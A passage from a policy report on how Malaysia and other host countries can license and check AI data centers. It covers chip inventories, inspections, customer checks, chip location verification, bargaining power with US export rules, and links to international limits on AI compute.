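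This is advice, so an operator that ignores it doesn't necessarily break Malaysian law, but operators have other reasons to follow it. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Singapore company DayOne, which leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, began telling lenders on November 24 that it was ending the contract. MITI announced the advisory the same day, so the advisory may have influenced DayOne's decision. But DayOne is also preparing to sell shares in the United States, and a Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch" a company under a US probe. DayOne would probably have cut ties without the advisory.

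Ending a lease also creates a risk that the advisory doesn't address, because controlled chips are easiest to lose when they are being moved. An 18-megawatt hall can hold about 12,900 H100s, by the rule of thumb that an AI data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips. If the hall is full when the tenant leaves, somebody has to move thousands of chips. A host that orders or encourages an eviction should first count the chips and find out where they are going.

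A blacklist also covers only companies that officials have already identified. The owners of a listed company could register a new one, and an operator that only checked names against the list would accept it as a customer.

### Is Malaysia planning one law or two?

Malaysia has announced two measures that could fill these gaps. On October 19, the Ministry of Economy said that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill would go to the cabinet in 2027. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) describes a bill about energy, water and benefits for the local digital economy, and doesn't mention chips. On November 12, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data center operations, including their use of advanced chips. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) doesn't connect this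 law to the October bill.

The different ministries and purposes suggest two separate measures, but they overlap somewhat. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says the monitoring law would also make operators pay for electricity capacity they reserve and don't use. Johari's ministry was already planning this charge before the monitoring law became public. The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026) reported the charge in October as a policy to stop companies from reserving power they don't use, and it would fit naturally in an energy bill.

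As of early December, Malaysia appears to have two proposals that could still become one law. The cabinet isn't due to consider the bill until 2027, so officials have time to add chip reporting to it.

Whether Malaysia uses a data center statute or a trade law affects who has to report. A data center statute would naturally regulate the operator, which may not own any of the chips. A trade law could require the importer to report, which in Speedmatrix's case was the tenant. The importer's reports would be more accurate, but the operator is easier to find and risks losing its building if it doesn't comply. Malaysia could require both to report and compare their reports.

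Under the law Johari described, companies planning data centers would disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processors they are bringing in. That would supply the missing import figure for new sites. The law might not cover the 55 data centers already operating in November, or tenants that arrive after the application. Johari's description also doesn't include remote users, so if the allegation about Alibaba is true, a company could have correctly reported every chip in the building without mentioning Alibaba.

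### Estimating chips from electricity use

Malaysia also wants to use electricity consumption to check what operators declare. Suppose a data center draws 20 megawatts. By the same rule of thumb, about 10 of those megawatts correspond to the rated power of its chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B300 at 1,400, so the building could hold

10 million watts ÷ 700 watts ≈ 14,300 H100s

10 million watts ÷ 1,400 watts ≈ 7,100 B300s

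The B300s would have nearly twice the combined TPP, so an official who knew only the electricity use could overestimate the number of chips by a factor of two and underestimate their computing power by nearly as much, or the reverse.

Chips also don't run at full power all the time. If the whole building used 70% of its rated power on average, a reading of 20 megawatts could mean there were about 20,400 H100s or 10,200 B300s. If the halls contained ordinary servers, the same reading could mean there were no AI chips at all. Tom's Hardware names this variation in power use as one flaw in the Malaysian plan, and the lack of physical audits as another.

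Officials' estimates would be even less accurate if they used the power a company has reserved. Malaysian data centers were drawing about 47% of their declared maximum demand of 1,276 megawatts, according to The Edge Malaysia, so an estimate based on declared demand would have been more than twice as high as one based on actual consumption. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that the Energy Commission suspected speculative applications. The charge for unused capacity should make declarations more honest, as should the requirement to declare demand year by year as a site grows, described in w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*.

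Electricity data is much too coarse to enforce the US limit on Chinese remote users. The limit is equal to about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, and even the H100s need little power:

760 × 700 watts × 2 ≈ 1.1 megawatts

That is about 1% of the total on the 100-megawatt campus, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide it. Separate meters for each hall would help officials see smaller changes. But electricity use wouldn't change if the tenant switched 760 chips from a Malaysian bank to a Chinese developer with a similar workload.

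Electricity readings are more useful for catching large discrepancies. In the Megaspeed records, Speedmatrix's largest orders include 3,450 servers with H100s and 3,066 with H200s. Such servers normally hold eight chips, so the orders add up to about 52,000 chips if none of the entries overlap. Running them at full power would take around 73 megawatts. If Speedmatrix received them all and its halls drew only 20 megawatts, officials would have good reason to ask where the rest were. Some might still be waiting to be switched on, since new servers can wait months for a power connection. A reading of 73 megawatts wouldn't prove that all the chips were there, because other equipment could be using the power.

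More detailed power readings might help officials tell AI chips from ordinary servers. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (The Star, 2026) reports that demand at AI sites swings fast enough to wear out batteries, generators and cooling equipment. A monthly bill doesn't show these swings, so officials would need readings at least every few seconds. Even then, batteries can smooth out the swings before they reach the utility's meter.

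### How other checks compare with electricity data

| Check | What it can show | Cost | Main error | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | Very large gaps between declared and running equipment | Low, as utilities already meter the site | Chip model and workload are unknown | Overall activity |
| Inventory | Declared model, number and owner of chips | Low to moderate | False or outdated entries | Capacity and expansion plans |
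| Inspection | Whether declared chips are in the racks | High for each visit | Small losses escape a small sample | Layout, cooling and security |
| Customer identity check | Who rents the chips and who owns that company | Moderate, and continuous | Resellers and hidden owners | Customer names and contract sizes |
| Location verification | Roughly where a working chip is | Low for each check once the system exists | Slow networks cause false alarms | Location of each chip |

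The cost rankings are rough, since costs depend on how many chips and customers a site has. These costs should also be weighed against the cost of having no records. In the week the Megaspeed story broke, YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled. Better records wouldn't have prevented all of this, because investors were also waiting for new US rules, but they might have helped some operators prove sooner that they were unaffected.

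### Inventories and inspections

An inventory should list each chip's model and serial number, its owner and the hall where it is installed. A figure for total computing power isn't enough, because it doesn't tell an inspector how many servers to look for. Under one Megaspeed agreement, Apex was to receive 44,820 petaflops, or 44.8 million trillion operations per second. That could mean about 3,000 B300s working with 4-bit numbers, or about 22,600 H100s working with 8-bit numbers.

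Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the inventory and ask to see those chips. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 59 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, which is perhaps a day's work for a small team. But if only 200 of the campus's 35,700 B300s are missing, they need to check about 530 for the same chance. A host can therefore catch large losses with little work, but catching a loss the size of the US threshold takes far more.

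The formula assumes that inspectors choose the sample and that the company can't prepare for it. If the operator knows which racks the inspectors will open, the result is much less reliable. Inspectors also need the right to enter the tenant's hall, and host governments should write this right into the tenant's license or lease before the servers arrive.

Companies can reasonably object to these visits because the arrangement of racks, cooling and network cables can reveal how a developer builds its clusters. Inspectors can limit this exposure by checking serial numbers without copying network plans or connecting anything to the servers. But such an inspection would not show who uses the chips remotely, because a chip looks the same whoever rents it.

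### Customer identity checks

Megaspeed's contracts show that an identity check may have to trace customers through several companies. Its records include about $300 million in cloud agreements between its own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. If Malaysia had asked Speedmatrix to name its direct customer under those agreements, Speedmatrix could have correctly named another Megaspeed company. The next customer in the chain might have been Apex, also in Singapore, and Malaysia would have had to ask about Apex's ultimate parent to find Alibaba.

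Financial ties other than ownership may also matter. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes one between Alibaba and Megaspeed. A customer that has put down billions of dollars in deposits may have a lot of influence over a cloud company without owning a share in it. The US headquarters test wouldn't necessarily count this influence, so a host that cares about it should ask cloud companies to disclose large deposits and loans as well as shareholdings.

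Nvidia itself requires cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to Teoh. That cap is far looser than the US limit. If DayOne's 18 megawatts were full of H100s, 49% of them would be about 6,300 chips, more than eight times the 760 that Chinese customers can use without a US license.

A host country would be unwise to rely on a chip company's checks alone, because the company also has an interest in making sales. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, Bloomberg reports, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A company that new has no record to examine, although Nvidia may have known the people behind it. Nvidia has since examined Malaysian buyers more closely, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which cites the Financial Times.

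The tenant is usually the best source, because it needs to know how many chips each customer used to bill them. A host could ask tenants to report each large customer's name, ultimate parent company, chip model and chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The report should include the highest number of chips used at once as well as the monthly total, because a customer that rents 200 B300s for a 30-day month and one that rents 1,000 for six days both use 144,000 chip-hours.

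These checks wouldn't require tenants to hand over customers' programs or data. They also wouldn't show what the customers did with the chips, so they couldn't confirm that a Chinese company was using the chips only for the recommender systems that the US rule exempts. Thailand's telecom regulator, which wants access to information about data center customers, would face the same limitation.

Many tenants already have to investigate their customers' owners to satisfy American suppliers, so sending the host a copy of their findings should add little work. False answers are harder to deal with. Pinsent Masons notes that Singapore has charged three men in a $390 million fraud case over suspected sales of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Prosecution can deter people from lying to suppliers, but it comes after the chips have gone. Regulators can find some false answers earlier by comparing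 the tenant's report with company registers and payment records.

### Verifying a chip's location

Chip location verification tries to detect movement without sending an inspector. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds. The computer checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, or about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the reply time gives a maximum distance:

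maximum distance = ½ × reply time × 300 kilometers per millisecond

If a computer in Johor gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Johor, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip isn't in China, unless somebody has extracted its key. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has moved, because a busy network can cause the same delay, and a chip that is switched off doesn't reply at all.

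Timing a chip's replies can't locate it precisely. Parts of Johor are only a few kilometers from Singapore, a distance that changes the reply time by a few hundredths of a millisecond, so the method wouldn't reliably show which country a chip was in. Officials could use it to decide where to send inspectors, starting with the chips that replied slowly or stopped replying.

Location checks would help with the allegation that Megaspeed's chips went to China, but not with the one about Alibaba and YTL, in which the chips stayed in Johor and the customer used them remotely. Even with perfect tracking, a host would still need to ask its tenants who their customers are.

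If Nvidia runs the system, an American company has a map of every working chip in the host country, which the US government could try to obtain. The host government could instead put the trusted computers in its own agency, but it would still need the manufacturer's help to confirm that each key belongs to a real chip. It could make that help a condition of approving large sites. It could also share individual locations with other governments only when it suspects diversion.

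## How much bargaining power a host country has

A host country can write inspection rights, customer checks and local ownership into its licenses, but a company will accept these terms only if it would lose more by staying away or leaving. How much it would lose changes over the life of a data center. It also depends on what else the host can offer, which helps explain why Washington treated the Gulf states and Malaysia so differently in 2026.

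### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to the host government. Before a company digs a mine, it can choose among countries, and a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has spent the money, it can't move the mine, so the government can raise taxes, demand local ownership or even take the mine over. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms go out of date once the investor can't recover its money by leaving.

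Investors who expect sudden rule changes ask for higher returns, commit for shorter periods or build somewhere else. A host that presses one company for concessions may therefore get worse terms from the next one, or lose it to another country.

Vernon's idea fits mines and oil fields best. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in 1987 and found that the bargain didn't generally go out of date there, partly because companies kept bringing technology that the host still needed. An AI data center has features of both a mine and a factory. A company can't move the building or the substation, but it can move the chips, which lose most of their value within a few years. The host usually needs US approval to get new ones. Computing work can move even faster than chips, because a company can copy a finished model to another country within hours.

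### A five-year example

Suppose the fictional 100-megawatt campus costs $1 billion to build, including its grid connection. The tenants spend about $1.8 billion to fill it with 35,700 B300s, at $50,000 each including servers and networking. The building loses its value evenly over 20 years and the chips over five. If the companies leave, the operator loses the building's remaining value. The tenants take their chips but lose a quarter of their remaining value to shipping, damage and downtime.

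| Time | Operator's loss from leaving | Tenants' loss from leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Opening day | $1,000 million | $450 million | $1,450 million |
| After 1 year | $950 million | $360 million | $1,310 million |
| After 2 years | $900 million | $270 million | $1,170 million |
| After 3 years | $850 million | $180 million | $1,030 million |
| After 4 years | $800 million | $90 million | $890 million |
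| After 5 years | $750 million | $0 | $750 million |

The total is the most the host could take through new taxes or conditions before the companies would be better off leaving. It jumps on opening day, as Vernon would predict, then falls by almost half over the next five years. In principle, a host could get $1 billion from the companies after three years but not after four.

The decline is much steeper for the tenants, who have the chips and the customer records. After five years they must decide whether to spend another $1.8 billion, so they are in roughly the same position as before construction. The host still has strong bargaining power over the operator, but an operator without tenants has no income to tax. This is another reason to settle inspection rights before the first servers arrive, and the host should expect to bargain again when the tenants replace their chips.

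Host policy can change these numbers. Malaysia already requires a permit to export advanced American chips. If a host refused to issue such permits, tenants that left would lose the full remaining value of their chips, which is $1.8 billion on opening day and $360 million after four years. That would be close to confiscation, and American suppliers would probably stop sending new chips. Data localization is a milder way to raise the cost of leaving.

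A host that can supply power quickly also has bargaining power before construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center costs and found that speed matters more than electricity prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life. If a host could connect such a data center a year sooner than any rival, it could attach conditions costing up to about that much and still be the better choice. In the example, this is only a third of the bargaining power the host has on opening day, but the host can use it without breaking a promise.

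### What the Gulf states negotiated

The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia announced large chip purchases the same week. The main companies are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund founded that month. *Nowhere to Hide*, from the newsletter Power Shift Chronicles, gives Humain's capacity targets.

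| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 by 2034 (Humain) |
| Chips under discussion in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Several hundred thousand over five years, starting with 18,000 |
| Chips authorized in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or equivalent, for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or equivalent, for Humain |
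| Investment promised in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
| License terms after July 2026 | No license for the government and approved companies | License still required |

The UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to bring its rules against diversion closer to American ones. Reuters reported a draft that put the number of chips at 500,000, most of which would have gone to American companies working in the UAE.

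Washington authorized much smaller quantities in November 2025. The GB300 uses the same processor as the B300, so 35,000 of them would fill roughly one 100-megawatt campus. That was about a third of G42's yearly share in the draft, and about 5% of what Humain would need to fill its 2030 capacity. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals.

In July 2026 the UAE got considerably better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a final rule from BIS, moved the country from Country Group D:4, one of the groups that face license requirements for advanced chips, to a favored group. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, no longer need licenses for these chips. Everyone else in the UAE still does, including state-owned corporations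 that aren't on the list of exempt companies. A company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS changes the date. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. The UAE, the most successful host so far, may therefore keep its access to chips by letting its leading AI company become American, which would give the US government legal authority over the company as well as the chips. The approval also doesn't override BIS's end-use rules, so the November limit on Chinese remote users should apply in Abu Dhabi too.

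The UAE's bargaining power came largely from outside the data center business. BIS cites the country's investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026 according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chips as a reward for that help. Few middle powers could offer anything similar. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the UAE alongside the United States at the top for data center competitiveness, largely because big projects move fastest there, but BIS doesn't mention power supply among its reasons.

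It is harder to say how many chips have arrived. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had licenses for 60,400 more. For G42 and Humain, the authorizations show only what they may buy. In October 2026, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's plans for the region hadn't changed despite the war (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but that doesn't show how many chips have been delivered.

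According to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Talal Al Kaissi argues that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security. He is chief executive of Core42, one of the main beneficiaries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that the Gulf projects could put some of America's most important strategic assets in an unstable region. If that happens, Vernon's argument would also apply to the US government, which would have a stake in the UAE's safety and goodwill that it couldn't easily withdraw.

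### Malaysia's response to the November rule

Malaysia had far less to offer when BIS announced its remote access rule on November 16, 2026. Two days later, trade minister Johari said data center operators should comply. He called the chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once the requirements were clear. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that he wanted Washington to explain the licensing process and the treatment of services for third parties.

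Investors had already reacted on November 17, when shares of MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35%, to 2.71 ringgit, and shares of Critical Holdings fell by as much as 19.51%, to 1.65 ringgit (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026). These were intraday lows, so the closing losses may have been smaller. The falls triggered a suspension of intraday short selling in five stocks (The Star, *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension*, 2026). Both MN and Critical are engineering contractors, which suggests that investors worried more about future construction than about rent from existing data centers.

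They had some reason to worry. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the maximum power demand of the 117 projects at about 23,500 megawatts. Malaysia's operating capacity is around 1,400 megawatts by the industry estimate, so more than nine-tenths of the planned demand may still be unbuilt. In Vernon's terms, most of the capital isn't sunk yet, and the investors can still withdraw. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed.

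Johari's decision makes sense given the alternatives. A Malaysian order to ignore the rule wouldn't have produced any chips, because the suppliers would still have had to obey US law. It would also have put other American business at risk. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China.

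Compliance still has a price. Malaysia gave up some of its business with Chinese customers and got no exemption for Malaysian companies in return.

### The US–Malaysia trade agreement

Malaysia had already promised to cooperate on export controls a year earlier. On October 26, 2025, it signed a trade agreement with the United States. Several clauses of the agreement, which MITI published as *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, would affect data centers.

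| Article | What Malaysia agreed to | What it could mean for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Not discriminate against US digital services, and allow business data to cross "trusted borders" | Limits strict data localization and rules aimed at American companies |
| 3.3 | Consult the United States before new digital trade agreements that threaten essential US interests | Gives Washington an early say in some regional deals |
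| 3.4 | Not require American companies to transfer technology or use a particular technology | Malaysia couldn't make an American tenant install Chinese chips |
| 5.2 | Align with US export controls and help restrict dealings with companies on the Entity List | Malaysian officials would help enforce American rules |
| 6.1 | Facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years | Similar to the Gulf pledges, but much smaller |

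The Malaysian government reads Article 5.2 narrowly. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says the clause "merely" provides for cooperation, subject to Malaysian law. But the article says Malaysia shall "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", through its own regulatory process. This commitment is hard to reconcile with the ministry's later position that Malaysia doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The ministry's November advice not to host the blacklisted companies is close to what the article describes, although Malaysia had other reasons for giving it.

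In return, Article 5.2 says the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its export controls. This is weaker than what the UAE got, because it promises nothing specific. A year later, BIS listed Malaysia among the five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

The US–Malaysia trade agreement does not appear to be in force. Its main obligations start when it enters into force (Cassidy Levy Kent, *The US–Malaysia Agreement*), and Malaysia still hadn't ratified it in June 2026 (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In July, Johari promised to consult members of parliament before the government decided on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Five opposition members had sued over the agreement, and the government applied to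 have the suit struck out (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026).

The agreement with the United States affects Malaysia's choices anyway, because the government is relying on it in tariff talks. The United States already charges a 10% tariff over forced labor and has proposed another 18% over excess production capacity, which would bring the total to 28%. Johari points out that the agreement commits the United States to a maximum of 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). The talks are due to run until March 2027 (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026).

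A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Malaysia exported 198.65 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024. If the tariffs applied to all of them, the difference between 28% and 19% would be

198.65 billion × 9% ≈ 18 billion ringgit a year

The real amount would be smaller, since the United States exempts some goods and American importers would bear part of the cost. But most of the exposed companies make electronics, rubber gloves and other goods unrelated to AI. A government that fought Washington over rented chips would also risk those companies' sales during the negotiation.

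### Chinese chips as an alternative

A host could reduce its dependence on American approval by buying Chinese chips. Even the possibility may strengthen its bargaining position, because the US government wants to keep Chinese suppliers out of foreign data centers. The Center for a New American Security (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have "critical leverage" over the rules for its use.

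There is little evidence so far of large deployments of Huawei's AI chips outside China, and the best-known case mostly shows how difficult they are. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that a national AI project would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. The trade ministry called it a private project, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed any deals.

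Even the full Malaysian order would have been small. The 910C, Huawei's leading chip at the time, has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so 3,000 of them would have matched about 600 B300s by that measure, or less than 2% of the fictional campus.

Limited supply was one obstacle to buying Huawei's AI chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, mostly for customers in China. Huawei has improved its chips since then, but a host that wants tens of thousands of them still has to compete with Chinese buyers.

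American law also discouraged host countries from turning to Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Ascend chips without its permission could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A host that installed Ascend chips in one data hall might therefore risk its supply of Nvidia chips for the others. American tenants wouldn't use the Ascend hall anyway. Ascend chips are more practical for a country that American rules already bar from buying Nvidia chips, or for a ministry that runs modest models on its own servers.

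Some hosts have gained more by giving up Chinese technology. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove its Huawei equipment, which probably made the later chip agreements easier to reach. But a host can make this concession only once, and a country that never had many Chinese suppliers has little to offer.

### When investors can sue

A host that changes the rules after a company has built a data center may have to pay compensation. The mining companies Vernon described often had little legal recourse, but most of today's more than 2,000 investment treaties let a foreign investor take the host government to international arbitration. Investors usually claim that a measure amounted to expropriation, or that it was unfair because the government had led them to expect something else.

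Spain faced around 50 such claims, and lost many of them, after it cut the subsidies it had promised to owners of solar and wind plants. Thailand ordered a gold mine belonging to the Australian company Kingsgate to close at the end of 2016, and Kingsgate started arbitration under the two countries' trade agreement. The Thai government renewed the mine's leases in 2022 while the case was pending. These cases may help explain why Thailand protected data centers with early construction permits from its strictest new standards.

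An ownership cap could be riskier than a noise limit. Suppose the fictional campus is in Thailand, and a new telecom license forces the Singaporean group to sell 51% of an operator whose building is worth $950 million. If buyers know that it has to sell, they might pay 30% less than the stake is worth:

$950 million × 51% × 30% ≈ $145 million

The group could try to recover that loss under the investment agreement among Southeast Asian countries. Thailand could answer that the cap protects national security or applies to everyone. Tribunals give governments room to make new rules in the public interest. In 2016, for example, one rejected Philip Morris' claim against Uruguay over its tobacco labeling rules. A transition period of several years would strengthen Thailand's defense and reduce the loss, since the group wouldn't have to accept the first offer.

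The American tenant would have less protection. Thailand's 1966 treaty with the United States gives American companies unusual ownership rights but doesn't let them take the government to arbitration. The treaty also excludes communications businesses from those ownership rights, which is another reason a move to a telecom license could matter to the tenant.

Treaty claims limit what a host can do to existing projects much more than what it can ask of new ones. They also don't help companies against the November rule, because it is an American measure, so an operator in Johor that loses its Chinese customers has no obvious claim against Malaysia.

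### Competition and dependence on Nvidia

Companies can also avoid a demanding host by building elsewhere, as Johor's growth during Singapore's pause suggests. New competitors keep appearing, including Trinidad and Tobago, which has natural gas and undersea cables, and Mauritius, which already hosts ten small telecom data centers (GZERO Media, 2026). Neither could replace Malaysia soon, but both could take smaller projects.

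Governments often respond by offering incentives, which can leave them with the cost of a data center and little of the benefit. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, warns that generous incentives can strain public finances. If companies value speed most, as the Carnegie Endowment found, a host may gain more by spending the same money on substations instead of tax breaks.

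Hosts also depend on Nvidia for most of their chips. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had halved its list of approved buyers in Asia, according to Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. A cloud company that Nvidia dropped from the list would have trouble expanding even if both its host government and BIS approved. It would have to look for chips from AMD or rent capacity from an American cloud company, and both are subject to the same US law.

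Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. A host can make its own hospitals and ministries less vulnerable to coercion by using smaller models that need fewer chips, an approach the World Bank recommends for other reasons. Smaller models don't help a host whose main business is renting advanced chips to foreigners.

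### Could hosts bargain together?

Four of the five countries in the November rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They could ask Washington for a common exemption for local companies, or agree on minimum license conditions so that developers couldn't play them off against each other. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the broader case at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should work together instead of negotiating alone with great powers.

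A pact between host countries on license conditions would be hard to keep. Suppose two equally attractive hosts compete for two campuses, and both ask for local benefits worth $200 million per campus. Each gets one campus and $200 million. If one host lowers its demand to $150 million, it gets both campuses and $300 million, and the other gets nothing. Each host therefore has a reason to break the pact. The hosts would need a way to detect and punish violations, but tax breaks and cheap electricity are easy to hide in a contract. Hosts outside the pact could also undercut both of them.

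The closest precedent for host countries bargaining together is ASEAN's response to American tariffs in 2025, and it isn't encouraging. In April, ASEAN's economic ministers issued a joint statement promising not to retaliate, but the members then negotiated separately. Malaysia and Cambodia signed their agreements with the United States on the same day, at an ASEAN summit in Kuala Lumpur, and the Malaysian government later faced questions about whether Cambodia had got a better deal.

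The same thing may be happening with chips. Singapore responded to the November rule by discussing it with American officials and "exploring trusted access for Singapore companies", in EconoTimes' words. If Singapore got an exemption, the other three would lose their most influential partner, and some data center business might move from Johor to Singapore. Washington could break up a joint position by offering an exemption to any of the four. Article 3.3 of the trade agreement might also require Malaysia to consult the United States before signing a regional digital trade pact that threatened essential US interests.

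The four countries also have little to threaten with. OPEC members could raise oil prices in the 1970s because they controlled the oil. ASEAN hosts control land and electricity, but American companies control the chips. According to an estimate that Epoch AI summarized, all the countries outside the United States and China together hold only about 18% of the world's AI compute, and ASEAN's share is smaller still. Losing Johor would inconvenience American companies, but they could build more in Texas, India or Abu Dhabi.

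Joint work on customer checks has better prospects because the United States wants it too. If the four countries used the same standard and shared the results, a customer that Malaysia turned away couldn't get around the refusal by registering a new company in Thailand. The Megaspeed case showed the need for this, since no single government could see the whole group. The hosts could then offer BIS reliable records and ask it to exempt local companies that pass the checks. ASEAN normally decides by consensus, and most of its 11 members have few AI chips. But Malaysia and Singapore already work together against chip smuggling and could start without the others.

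## Whether host-country licensing helps or hinders international limits on AI compute

The American chip rules limit what Chinese companies can use, whereas a broader agreement would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI model. No such agreement exists, and President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in October 2026, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). There is some demand for one, though. In a July letter, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

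Licensing matters to international limits on AI compute because a treaty binds governments, which must then apply its rules to companies on their territory. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed a law in 1998 that applied the convention's duties to American companies. Malaysia would likewise have to apply a compute treaty's limits to a data center in Johor.

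### What an agreement would need

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for limiting AI through its chips. Computing power is easier to detect, measure and withhold than data or algorithms, and very few companies make advanced chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) covers cloud companies' record keeping and "compute accounting," which means adding up how much computing a customer uses.

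The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of AI much smarter than people, has drafted a full treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that could halt the most advanced AI development for decades. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. But a milder agreement would need most of the same parts, and host countries already have powers that could supply some of them.

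| What an agreement needs | What the MIRI draft requires | Host power that could supply it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sites | Location, number, type and serial numbers of chips, updated at least every 90 days | Reporting duties for operators and chip importers | Singapore's new law doesn't mention chips, and Malaysia's planned one might cover only new sites |
| Threshold | Ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations | License condition on tenants | Hosts set their thresholds in megawatts or revenue |
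| Reports on large runs | Code, data and estimated size before any run above 10²² operations | Duty on tenants to notify the regulator | Operators can't see the programs, and many tenants need no license |
| Inspection | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, and access to suspected sites within 24 hours | Right of entry in licenses and leases | Singapore's inspectors normally need consent or a warrant |
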